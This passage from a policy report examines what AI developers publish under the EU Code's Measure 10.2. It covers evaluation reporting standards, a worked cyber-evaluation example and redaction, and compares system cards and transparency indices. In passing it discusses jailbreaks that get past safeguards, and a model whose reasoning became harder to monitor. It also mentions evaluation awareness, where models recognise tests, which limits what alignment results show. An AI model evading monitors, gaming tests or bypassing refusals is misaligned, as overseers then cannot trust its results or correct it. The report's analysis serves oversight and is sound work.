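| 7.4: reports by outside evaluators and security reviewers | Link to them, or describe them if they are confidential | Evaluators keep control over publishing their own findings |
| 7.5: changes that affect systemic risk more widely | Publish what weakens mitigations; withhold new training methods | Cheaper training methods could spread dangerous capabilities |

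Companies can find a checklist of these items in *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote for developers to adapt.

The comparison of risk with and without mitigations is probably the most useful item on the list. Measure 7.3 requires the figure without mitigations to come from a "fully elicited" model, meaning that testers have used good prompts, suitable tools and sometimes extra training to bring out everything it can do. A company that publishes only the figure with mitigations hides how much it relies on them. If somebody finds a way round the model's refusals after release, the figure without mitigations becomes the relevant one.

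Risk estimates also need definitions. The Chapter lets a signatory express a risk as a word such as "moderate", as a position in a grid of probability and impact, or as a range of percentages and euros. Signatories usually compare the model with *risk tiers* that they define in their Frameworks. In METR's example, a model reaches the cyber tier when it succeeds half the time at challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. The summary should repeat the tier's definition, because "below our cyber tier" means very little to a reader who doesn't have it.

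Internal use is easy to leave out because a summary normally accompanies a product launch. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. Measure 7.1 covers a model's use in developing, overseeing and evaluating other models, and the public summary should too.

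A public summary should include some of the information covered by Measure 7.5. Two of the measure's examples, new scaling laws and more efficient architectures, make it look like the best candidate for complete removal, but another is a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) recounts that OpenAI reported such a change for GPT-6 Astra: monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable, and OpenAI released it anyway, treating the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard. Readers of the summary need to know this, and OpenAI could publish it without revealing how it trained the model.

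### Standards for reporting evaluations

AI developers published documents like this well before the Code. In 2019, Mitchell and colleagues proposed the *model card*, a standard format for describing what a model is and how it performs. Companies still call their reports on new models "model cards" or "system cards", but the format has never included a standard way to describe tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

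In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) try to fill that gap with a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting evaluations. They developed it with comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

| Group | Criteria | What the company should report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The capability and threat in question; which scores would show that the capability is present or absent; an example question with an answer |
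| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number of items; the answer format and scoring; who wrote and checked the answer key. For human graders, who they were, how they graded and how far they agreed. For an automated grader, which model it was, how it graded and whether anyone validated it |
| Elicitation | 3 | The exact version tested; the safeguards active and any attempts to bypass them; the prompts, tools and computing resources used |
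| Model performance | 3 | Suitable statistics, such as the average and the best score; the margin of error and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | With a human baseline: who took part, how they scored and under what conditions. Without one: why not, and what other comparison gives the score meaning |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion and the evidence for it; what would have overturned it, and whether the company registered this in advance; a forecast; the time available to consider the results before release; notable disagreements |

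Some criteria are alternatives, so between 19 and 23 apply to most evaluations. A report earns one point for each criterion it meets fully and half a point for each where it meets only the stated minimum. The information has to be in the report itself, so a company that uses a published benchmark gets no credit for human scores that appear only in the original paper.

STREAM grades only reporting, so a company can score full marks for a frank description of a bad test. It also covers only benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons, though McCaslin and colleagues expect it would be fairly easy to extend to cyberattacks. They warn that it is not sufficient for *uplift studies*, experiments that measure how much better people perform a task with the model's help.

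STREAM appears still to be at its first version, but a revised edition of METR's example Framework commits the developer to following it. The IAPS guide offers a common standard for reports on internal use that should satisfy the Code as well as the Californian and New York laws on frontier AI. The AAIMES Network, a group of government AI institutes in which the AI Office's safety unit takes part, sets out broader principles in *What information should AI evaluators share?* It asks every evaluator to state the purpose of a test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the result and any conflict of interest. STREAM's criteria don't include conflicts of interest, but disclosing them matters in a public summary because the company that wants to sell the model has usually run the tests.

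### A recommended list of contents

The next table combines the Code with the STREAM reporting standard. "Minimum" marks what Measure 10.2 expressly requires in any published summary of a Model Report. "Model Report" marks what the Code requires in the full report, which a fair summary should also include. "STREAM" marks what that standard specifies, at least for the evaluations it covers.

| Heading | What to publish | Basis |
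|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What the model can do, and what is new compared with the company's earlier models | Model Report |
| Capabilities | Which version the company tested, with which tools and how much computing time | Model Report, STREAM |
| Limitations | Tasks on which the model fails, how often and under what conditions | Model Report, in part |
| Limitations | How much results vary between repeated attempts | STREAM, in part |
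| Risks | The conclusion on each systemic risk, with the tier or scale defined | Minimum; the definition comes from the Framework |
| Risks | The main results behind each conclusion, with margins of error and a human or other baseline | Model Report, STREAM |
| Risks | Results without safeguards beside results with them | Model Report, STREAM |
| Risks | What would change the conclusion | Model Report, STREAM |
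| Mitigations | Each type of safety and security mitigation, and the risk it addresses | Minimum |
| Mitigations | How well the mitigations held up when testers attacked them, and their known weaknesses | Model Report, STREAM |
| Mitigations | Which attackers the company's security is meant to stop | Model Report |
| Remaining uncertainty | Assumptions about how people will use the model | Model Report |
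| Remaining uncertainty | Disagreements over the results, and how long staff had to consider them | STREAM |
| Remaining uncertainty | What the company expects to change in the coming months | Model Report, STREAM |
| Remaining uncertainty | What the company removed, and on which ground | STREAM, for sensitive test details |

Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A summary should therefore contain at least one conclusion on each. If it leaves one out, it should give the reason.

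The entries under "limitations" have the weakest basis in the Code. Measure 7.1 requires a description of the model's capabilities and "propensities" (its tendencies to behave in certain ways), and the Chapter's list of risky propensities includes poor reliability and making things up. But the measure does not require a plain list of what the model does badly.

### How to state a limitation

A useful statement about a model's mistakes names the task, gives a rate and describes the test conditions. "The model can make mistakes" doesn't help readers because it is true of every model. The rate also has to be the right one, as a recent benchmark illustrates.

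*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 sets of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers also used six answers per question to estimate how often a model would be right all 16 times if asked each variant in a set four times. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure.

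A model's single-try score and its score for getting 16 answers in a row right cannot replace each other. If a model had an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right, it would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. The leading models did better than that because their errors cluster on particular questions. The single-try score alone doesn't show how much the errors cluster, so a company whose customers depend on consistency has to publish both scores.

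The average also hides where the errors occur. Across all 18 models, 73% of wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, most often from misjudging a position or miscounting objects. With these data, Google could state a limitation of Gemini 4 Carbon like this:

Gemini 4 Carbon answered simple questions correctly 95.6% of the time on a single try, but it would answer all four variants of a question correctly, four times each, only 80.5% of the time. For questions about what an image shows, the figure was 70%. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high added three points on the image questions and 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks.

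A firm that wants patients to photograph their insurance cards could act on this. It would test image reading separately, have a person check the results, and not expect to fix the problem by paying for more reasoning.

Such a statement should come with two cautions. First, Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the scores do not measure how often a model errs in everyday use. Second, the benchmark does not show that the model is less reliable than a person. People answered 91% of the original questions correctly, but each person answered a question only once and did not see the variants.

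### One evaluation, two summaries

Dangerous capabilities need the same care, and a company has more reason to choose flattering numbers for them. Suppose a signatory tests whether its new model can carry out cyberattacks. It gives the model one attempt at each of 300 tasks, which involve finding and exploiting a flaw in a small program. The model solves 186 tasks without safeguards, while the version on sale, which has safeguards, solves 12.

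The rates are 186/300 = 62% and 12/300 = 4%. Each is an estimate of how the model would do on similar tasks, and the usual formula for a 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the rate and n the number of tasks. It gives 5.5 percentage points for the first rate and 2.2 for the second. The formula becomes unreliable near 0% and 100%, so a careful company would use a refinement called the Wilson interval, which gives 56% to 67% and 2% to 7%. The same method reproduces the example in the AAIMES Network's guidance, where a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a range of 74% to 89%.

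The company also needs a human baseline, so it hires 12 professional penetration testers, people whom firms pay to break into their own systems. Each tester gets 25 of the tasks, with two hours per task and no AI. Together they solve 135 of the 300.

| Who attempted the tasks | Solved | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without safeguards | 186 of 300 | 62% | 56% to 67% |
| Model as sold | 12 of 300 | 4% | 2% to 7% |
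| Professional testers | 135 of 300 | 45% | 39% to 51% |

The human interval is too narrow because it treats 300 attempts by 12 people as if 300 people had made them. If the testers differ moderately in skill, the true margin of error is closer to ten points either way. The model without safeguards would still be above the human range, but only just.

From these data the company could write:

> With our safeguards in place, the model solved only 4% of cyberattack tasks, far below the 45% that human professionals achieved.

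Every number in the sentence is correct, and a reader would conclude that the model is a poor hacker. In fact it is a better one than the professionals on these tasks, and the safeguards are all that stands in the way. The sentence compares a restricted model with unrestricted people. A sound version would be:

> Without safeguards, the model solved 62% of 300 short hacking tasks (95% interval 56–67%). Twelve professional testers with two hours per task solved 45%. With safeguards, the model solved 4% (2–7%) in single attempts that did not include efforts to bypass the safeguards.

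The last clause matters because real attackers try again. If every attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, someone who tried the same task ten times would succeed at least once about a third of the time (1 − 0.96¹⁰ = 34%). But if the safeguards always fail on the same 12 tasks and never on the others, repeating an attempt gains nothing. A single run cannot distinguish the two cases, which is a good reason to publish the number of runs. The Code also requires signatories that rely on safeguards to test them against deliberate attack, so the next sentence of the summary should give those results.

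How refusals are scored could also change the headline figure. Suppose the version without safeguards still refused 30 of the tasks it failed. A refusal does not show whether the model could have done the task. OpenAI counted refusals as successes in its capability tests of GPT-6 Astra. Martino Lena calls this a defensible choice about which error to prefer, but not a purely technical one. Under that rule, the model in the example scores 216 out of 300, or 72%. The company can use either rule if it states which.

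Even the sound sentence does not show how much harm the model could do. The tasks involve small programs and no defenders, and METR cautions that benchmark scores do not map clearly onto real-world harm. Professionals are also not the ideal comparison if the concern is that the model will turn amateurs into capable attackers. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues for measuring what a determined user gains from the model beyond what search engines, public documents and ordinary software already provide. To measure this, the company would need to give some amateurs the model and others only the internet. If it has not run such a study, it should say so in the summary under "remaining uncertainty".

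### What a company may remove

Measure 10.2 lets a signatory remove material to avoid making its mitigations less effective or to protect sensitive commercial information. The Chapter does not explain either ground further, so what the public sees depends largely on how broadly a company interprets them.

A fair test for withholding a detail about mitigations is whether it would help someone defeat a safeguard. In the 300-task example, the prompts that got 12 tasks past the safeguards clearly meet this test, at least until the company has fixed the problem. So do the threshold at which a filter blocks a message and the list of words it looks for. The number 12 does not meet it, because an attacker would learn from it only that the safeguards are imperfect, which any attacker will assume. The existence of a filter does not meet it either, because a user discovers the filter the first time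 it blocks something.

Whether to publish the 62% score is harder to decide. Thieves can learn from it that the model is worth stealing, although it does not help anyone get past a refusal. McCaslin and colleagues accept that drawing attention to a danger can itself be hazardous. Still, a group capable of stealing a frontier model can probably judge its value without a published score. Removing the score would mostly take information away from defenders, who need to know what attacks to prepare for.

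"Sensitive" commercial information seems to mean information that a competitor could use. The design of the network, the mix of training data and the date of the next release would usually qualify. A bad test result does not qualify merely because it might drive customers away. If it did, a signatory could remove the results of its risk assessment whenever they were unwelcome, even though the measure requires a high-level description of those results in every published summary. The same argument applies to the required description of mitigations. A company can cut detail from both descriptions, but it cannot use either ground for removal to omit them.

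Neither ground quite covers information that is dangerous in itself, such as a correct answer to a question about enhancing a virus. A signatory can leave it out without a ground, because a summary does not need to reproduce test answers, and publishing something that raises a systemic risk can hardly be "necessary" to mitigate one. Publishing test questions is a milder problem. They may end up in the training data of later models, which then score well because they have seen the answers. The AAIMES Network therefore advises evaluators to keep much of a test set private and describe how they built it. In a dangerous field, STREAM accepts an example question with its key details blacked out, as long as a reader can still see how hard the task was.

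The Code does not require a signatory to tell readers that it has removed anything. It should tell them, because otherwise they cannot distinguish a test that the company chose not to describe from one that it never ran. A good notice appears where the material would have been. It identifies the kind of information removed and the ground for removing it, and tells the reader whether the missing material would change the conclusion. It also names someone independent who has seen the original. STREAM adopts this last idea: the company gives the sensitive details to a third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and prints that party's statement in the report. For the example, the notice might read:

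> We have removed the prompts for the 12 tasks that the model solved despite its safeguards, because some still work. The AI Office has the full record. An outside evaluator has reviewed it and confirms the 4% figure.

If a provider writes only that "some content has been removed for safety reasons", readers cannot tell whether it left out one prompt or an entire failed evaluation.

### How much more to publish

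A company could follow all of this and still publish only a few pages. People disagree about whether it should go much further and publish most of the Model Report.

Those who want more detail in public summaries argue that the tests are still immature. Reed and colleagues (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, argue that detailed public reports would let a wide range of experts suggest better methods. Several developers already share such details privately with national AI safety institutes, but that reaches only a small part of the relevant expertise. The results of different studies are also hard to compare. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, the existing studies of how much models help wrongdoers, including those by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, have samples that are too small, lack control conditions and use inconsistent methods. Publishing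 more detail would not make their results comparable, but it would let readers see why they are not.

McCaslin and colleagues also cite past cases in which Volkswagen manipulated its emissions tests and Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. Both industries had regulators, which weakens the reply that the public can rely on the AI Office to read the full report. The comparison is imperfect, though, because those companies deceived regulators as well, and a company willing to do that could also mislead the public in a longer document.

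There is a strong security objection to publishing a full account of how testers broke a model's safeguards, because it would show others how to break them, and nobody in this debate seriously proposes doing so. The objection does not apply to results, margins of error, baselines or the reasons for a decision.

Preparing a public summary takes less extra work than it may seem. This matters because safety teams often work against a launch date, and every extra page takes time that they could spend on testing. The Code already requires providers to write up all relevant evaluation results, with methods and baselines, for the AI Office, so the additional work is mostly editing and deciding what to remove. McCaslin and colleagues drafted sample answers for their own criteria and found that a few sentences were enough for many of them.

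A more serious risk is that a fixed list of contents teaches companies to satisfy the list. The AAIMES Network warns that overly rigid reporting rules encourage gaming, and STREAM acknowledges that a flawed evaluation can meet its standard. A long report can also obscure its main finding. A company that expects hostile headlines may have its lawyers write the public version, or quietly skip optional tests that could go badly. The private Model Report limits this last danger because the AI Office should still receive the candid account, and the Code requires thorough testing whether or not the results are public.

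Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which providers have to make value judgements, such as how to count refusals or when to stop testing. Providers would record what they chose at each point and the principle behind it. They would remain free to choose, but outsiders could compare their choices and challenge them, which is hard now because such decisions tend to look like technical details. This would add little to the length of a summary and reveal almost nothing to an attacker, so it seems a better next step than asking for every detail of every test.

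The hardest part to publish is the account of how testers got the best performance out of a model. Experts need it because a low score may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. But the prompts and tools that raise a model's score on hacking tasks would also make it more useful to a hacker. The public summary can therefore probably include no more than a signed statement from an outside reviewer that the testing was thorough.

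## What providers publish and how good it is

Developers of the most capable models publish a lot about them, mostly in formats that predate the Code and keep their own names. A reader who wants to check whether a signatory has kept its commitment under Measure 10.2 first has to work out which document, if any, is the public summary.

### Which document is the summary?

OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as "our publicly available summary of OpenAI's Safety & Security Framework" for the purposes of the Code.

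OpenAI is less clear about what serves as the summary of its Model Reports. It writes in the same document that it records each model's results in a Model Report and also publishes details in system cards or other reports at launch. But it equates the Model Report with the "transparency report" that Californian law requires it to publish, which, taken literally, would mean that it publishes its Model Reports in full. More probably, it assesses each model once, writes up the results separately for the AI Office and the public, and regards the system card as the public version.

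OpenAI published a statement about the Code, *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), on 31 July, two days before the Commission could start enforcing the rules. The statement lists the company's system cards, outside testers, two frameworks and Model Spec (a public account of how it wants its models to behave), but does not present any of them as the summary of a Model Report. OpenAI's help page, *EU AI Act*, links to its training content summaries and offers a form for requesting model documentation, but refers readers to the system cards for safety results.

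Anthropic publishes more kinds of document. Its Transparency Hub, updated on 23 July 2026, lists a system card for each new model family and a Risk Report every three to six months. The Risk Reports cover threats, mitigations and overall risk, and outside parties may review them. Together, a system card and a Risk Report should contain most of what Measure 10.2 requires. But Anthropic lists both under older commitments, including the G7's code of conduct for AI developers and those that companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit. Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it says meets California's law "and other regulatory requirements". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on Google's framework, interprets those requirements as including the Code.

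Google uses a single framework, the Frontier Safety Framework, whose version 3.1 dates from 17 April 2026. Google DeepMind publishes the full results for a model in a safety report and a shorter account in a model card. This resembles the Code's division between a Model Report and a public summary, except that both of Google's documents are public. The company's page on the framework does not connect either document to the Code.

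The commentary expresses doubt that Anthropic and OpenAI needed separate compliance frameworks. A separate document shows which promises a company regards as legal ones. But it also lets the company promise regulators less than it promises everyone else, and readers have to compare the definitions in both documents to see the difference.

Mistral has signed the whole Code and publishes much less. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' policies, records a model card for Mistral Medium 3.5, last updated on 6 July. ConductAtlas warns that the model's resistance to having its instructions overridden is no substitute for deployers' own safety controls. Expert reviewers in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) advised Mistral to publish a full safety framework. The lack of a full published framework is not necessarily a breach of the Code, which commits Mistral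 to publish only if it has a model with systemic risk. If it does, the absence of a Framework summary would be hard to defend on the broad reading of "necessary".

Meta refused to sign the Code but has a public framework, and the same reviewers credited it with adding detail on how it identifies risks. Meta therefore tells the public more about how it handles severe risks than one company that signed the whole Code. DeepSeek, which also has not signed, has no public framework.

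The Code doesn't require signatories to label their summaries, so an ordinary system card satisfies Measure 10.2 if it has the right contents. But a company criticized for a gap in an unlabeled system card can reply that the card was never meant to be the summary.

### How good is a Framework summary?

OpenAI's is the only document here that its publisher expressly presents as one, and it is uneven. It defines three risk tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. A model reaches the top cyber tier if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets from a high-level goal. The definitions are specific enough to debate, but unlike METR's example tier, they do not include a success rate or a number of tasks,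 so two people could disagree about whether the same test results show that a model has reached a tier.

The Code makes harmful manipulation one of the four risks that every signatory must assess, but OpenAI sets no tiers for it, and readers of this summary cannot tell how much of this risk OpenAI would accept. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and prefers to monitor for manipulation after release rather than test for it beforehand. That may be sensible for influence campaigns, which depend on how many people use a model and for what.

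The section on outside experts also commits OpenAI to less than the Code requires. OpenAI writes that it "may" seek their input, which "may" include independent evaluators, while the Code requires independent evaluation unless one of two exceptions applies.

### Two system cards compared

The cards for two leading models of 2026 show what companies disclose about a particular release. Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) covers one model that the company sells in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model without those safeguards. The other card describes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The table compares both cards, and related documents from the two companies, with five items recommended for a public summary.

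| Item | Anthropic: Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation method | One card for both forms, so each result has to be matched to a form | Capability tests count refusals as successes; a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Results without safeguards | Results for Mythos come closest, though Mythos may have safeguards of its own | Counting refusals as successes gives an approximation |
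| Mitigations and their limits | Extra safeguards on Fable for high-risk tasks | Monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever outside users' Astra uses tools; OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol |
| External testing | The UK AI Security Institute had no access to Mythos 5.1 before release | OpenAI's framework makes outside evaluation optional |
| Stated removals | The June card for the previous version has a dated list of changes, including deleted text | Company policy allows redaction and summarising |

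Anthropic sells the same model in two forms, Fable and Mythos, so readers can compare their results to see roughly what the extra safeguards achieve. This works only if Anthropic ran the same tests on both.

OpenAI admits that Astra is harder to monitor and warns in the card that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, limits what its alignment tests can show. A public summary should contain limitations like these.

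The admission about monitoring also makes one favourable result harder to interpret. In a short safety overview of Astra, OpenAI reports that the model drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol did in the simulation. Astra may well behave better, but if the monitor relies on reading the model's reasoning, and that reasoning has become less informative, the monitor could also have missed some misbehaviour. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI would need to publish how often the monitor catches bad behaviour planted by testers, for both models.

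One figure for Astra's safeguards is easier to interpret. OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in tests of cyber *jailbreaks* (prompts written to get round a refusal), compared with 59% for Sol. That is a large improvement, but Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve.

The Anthropic release looks weakest on external testing. Martino Lena notes that the company withheld pre-release access to Mythos 5.1 from the UK AI Security Institute, and that a few days later its chief executive committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. Withholding access from the institute does not breach the Code, because the institute is only one possible tester. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic lists the institute, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and METR among the organisations that have tested its models, so a reader might assume that all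 three test every model.

Neither company reports removals well enough for a careful reader. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 opens with a list of changes made two days after publication, including a deleted footnote. This is good practice, but the list covers only text that Anthropic had already published, so readers can't learn from it what the company left out from the start.

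*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a voluntary safety policy that allows the company to redact or summarise results and safeguards "where necessary, such as to protect intellectual property or safety". "Such as" leaves room for other reasons, whereas Measure 10.2 allows removal on only two grounds. OpenAI also commits to providing information about safeguards only for models above its "High" threshold, but the Code requires any summary of a Model Report to describe the mitigations.

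A third card shows how companies handle models that are not their most capable. In its July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reasons that the model is no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 shows no new concerning alignment properties. This resembles the Code's "similarly safe or safer" test, and it helps that Anthropic names the comparison model. But the Code's test applies to each systemic risk, and comparing models "overall" is a weaker standard, because a model that is less capable overall can still be better at writing malware.

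### What the transparency indices count

Two groups regularly grade companies on their openness. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover the data, labour and computing power that go into a model, and the rest cover the model itself and what happens after release. The researchers asked 23 companies to report on their own practices. Seven of the 13 developers did, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public information.

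The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

The fall in the average score exaggerates how much openness declined. According to Stanford CRFM's summary, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the 2025 edition introduced new indicators and made several old ones harder to meet. It also added four companies, which scored 14, 14, 26 and 32. Without them, the average would have been about 49. Still, some of the decline was real. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

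Wan and colleagues found that companies usually disclosed tests of capabilities and risks, the subjects that matter most for a public summary, but often in too little detail for anyone else to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers could not tell how much of a high score came from memorized answers.

Signatories of the Code scored slightly higher than non-signatories, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. Counting xAI as a signatory, the eight signatories averaged 45 and the other five companies 34. This is weak evidence that the Code works. Without IBM, the signatories' average drops to 38. IBM sells mainly to businesses, and such companies scored well whether or not they had signed. The models in the index, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, also date from before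 the duties applied.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, grades companies on their conduct as well as their disclosure. For the Summer 2026 edition of its index, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June 2026. The evidence came from public sources and a voluntary company survey. Each expert could weight the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades but did not publish the individual ones. The table shows these results beside the transparency scores for the eight companies that appear in both indices.

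| Company | Signed the Code? | Transparency Index, December 2025 (out of 100) | Safety Index, July 2026: overall | Safety Index: information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 46 | C+ | B+ |
| Google | Yes | 41 | C | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | 35 | C | B- |
| DeepSeek | No | 32 | F | D- |
| Meta | No | 31 | D+ | D+ |
| Alibaba | No | 26 | D- | D |
| Mistral | Yes | 18 | F | D- |
| xAI | One chapter | 14 | F | D |

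Both indices put Anthropic, Google and OpenAI first, in that order or close to it, and both place Mistral near the bottom. DeepSeek does much better in Wan and colleagues' index than in the Future of Life Institute's. One likely reason is that Wan and colleagues give credit for basic facts about how a model works, which developers of open-weight models tend to disclose and on which Google and OpenAI scored nothing. The Future of Life Institute gives more weight to safety policies, and DeepSeek has published none. A downstream provider choosing a model might care more about how it works, while someone worried about cyberattacks might care more about the developer's safety policies.

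The Safety Index reviewers also noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. All except xAI had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels. A company can therefore weaken its commitments in the same update that adds disclosures, and a count of disclosures would miss the weakening.

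Neither index can show whether a disclosure is true. A company that reported a false error rate in convincing detail would get credit for reporting it, unless someone outside the company had evidence that it was false. The Safety Index reviewers can lower a company's grade when its behaviour contradicts its statements, but they depend on leaks, news reports and what the companies tell them. The institute says openly that it wants to put pressure on companies' reputations. This is no reason to dismiss the grades, but the difference between a C and a C+ is best treated as a matter of opinion.

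Companies also fall short on the one public document the Act requires from every provider. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports on a search for training content summaries around 2 August 2026. Among Chinese providers, the researchers found a summary only from MiniMax. Counting the missing summaries takes some judgement because related models may share one. If OpenAI built its Sol model on its Luna model, one summary might cover both, and Google's July 2026 summary covers the whole Gemini 3 Pro family. AIAL plans to expect separate summaries when related models carry systemic risk.

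### Comparing company practice with the Code

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, compares public documents from more than a dozen companies with the Code's safety and security measures. The researchers searched frameworks, model cards and similar documents for passages relevant to each measure. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

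This was useful evidence while the Code was still in draft, because it showed that much of what the drafters wanted was already normal somewhere in the industry. It is less useful as evidence of compliance, which the researchers state they did not assess. They worked from a draft with 16 commitments, which the final Chapter reduced to ten. Five companies out of a dozen or more is also a low threshold, and a policy shows what a company has promised to do, which may differ from what it did before its last release.

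In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute made similar comparisons with the Code's final text. Its *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the Code's rules on getting the best performance out of a model with what eight companies reported. For example, it notes that Anthropic varied the computing effort in its cyber tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gave the model five attempts at some weapons-related tasks. This comparison is closer to practice because it covers tests that companies say they ran. The institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) makes the same kind of comparison for decisions and responsibilities, but lists frameworks for only five of the eight companies because DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had none.

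### California and New York

American state law may explain the pattern of publication better than the Code does. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. According to METR's summary, the law requires every large frontier developer to publish a framework on its website describing how it handles catastrophic risk. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major company to set out how it would comply, and that it did so less than two weeks before the deadline.

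The Safety Index reviewers noted fuller frameworks from five companies, all large and American. One of them, Meta, has not signed the Code, while Mistral has signed it but may well be too small to be covered by California's SB 53. SB 53 plausibly has more effect than the Code, because its duty to publish is firm and the Code's is conditional. But five companies are not many to generalise from, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had frameworks before either set of rules existed.

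SB 53 also requires a *transparency report* for each new frontier model by the time of its release. According to TensorFeed, an AI news site, the report's main contents are the model's uses, modalities and restrictions, a summary of the catastrophic risk assessment, and the role of outside evaluators. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The table compares the state's rules with Measure 10.2.

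| Question | Measure 10.2 of the Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who publishes? | Signatories of the Safety and Security Chapter | Developers of frontier models; the duties on risk apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Which models? | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Is there a condition? | Publication must be necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk | No |
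| Which risks? | At least weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation | Certain risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident |
| Must it describe mitigations? | Yes, at a high level | The framework must; the report summarises steps taken under it |
| Must the company disclose removals? | No | Yes, with the reason, as far as the reason itself allows |

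A provider can meet both the EU and California rules with one document if it follows the stricter rule on each point. OpenAI has done this with its framework, which it offers to both regulators. The framework's definition of systemic risk includes California's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion. Its description of loss of control also borrows from the state law, and includes model behaviour that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

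A report written only for California would fall short in Europe in three ways. First, it would not adequately cover manipulation. The EU's definition of systemic risk includes harm to society and fundamental rights, and a campaign that used a model to mislead voters in several countries might do great harm of this kind without killing anyone or destroying property.

The second is mitigations. A company could summarise its risk assessment and refer readers to its framework for the safeguards, but the framework describes the company's general approach, while a European summary has to describe the safeguards for the specific model.

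The third is the choice of models. The 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples is presumed to carry systemic risk in the EU but falls outside SB 53. Real models can be in the same position. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. On those figures, California's duty to publish a transparency report would not apply to most of them. Anthropic publishes system cards for its new model families, but for many of its models the conditional European commitment may be the only specific rule that calls for one.

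Conversely, a summary that satisfies Measure 10.2 may not satisfy California's SB 53. Measure 10.2 does not require the summary to list the model's languages and intended uses or explain the role of outside evaluators, and it lets providers omit sensitive material without saying so. SB 53 requires developers to describe what they have redacted and keep the unredacted version for five years. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Measure 10.2 has no comparable rule, so European readers benefit from the Californian one when a provider publishes a single document to meet both sets of requirements.

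New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law, including the duties to publish a framework and transparency reports. A document that meets California's rules should need few changes for New York, but would have the same gaps under EU rules.

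## What documentation downstream providers must receive

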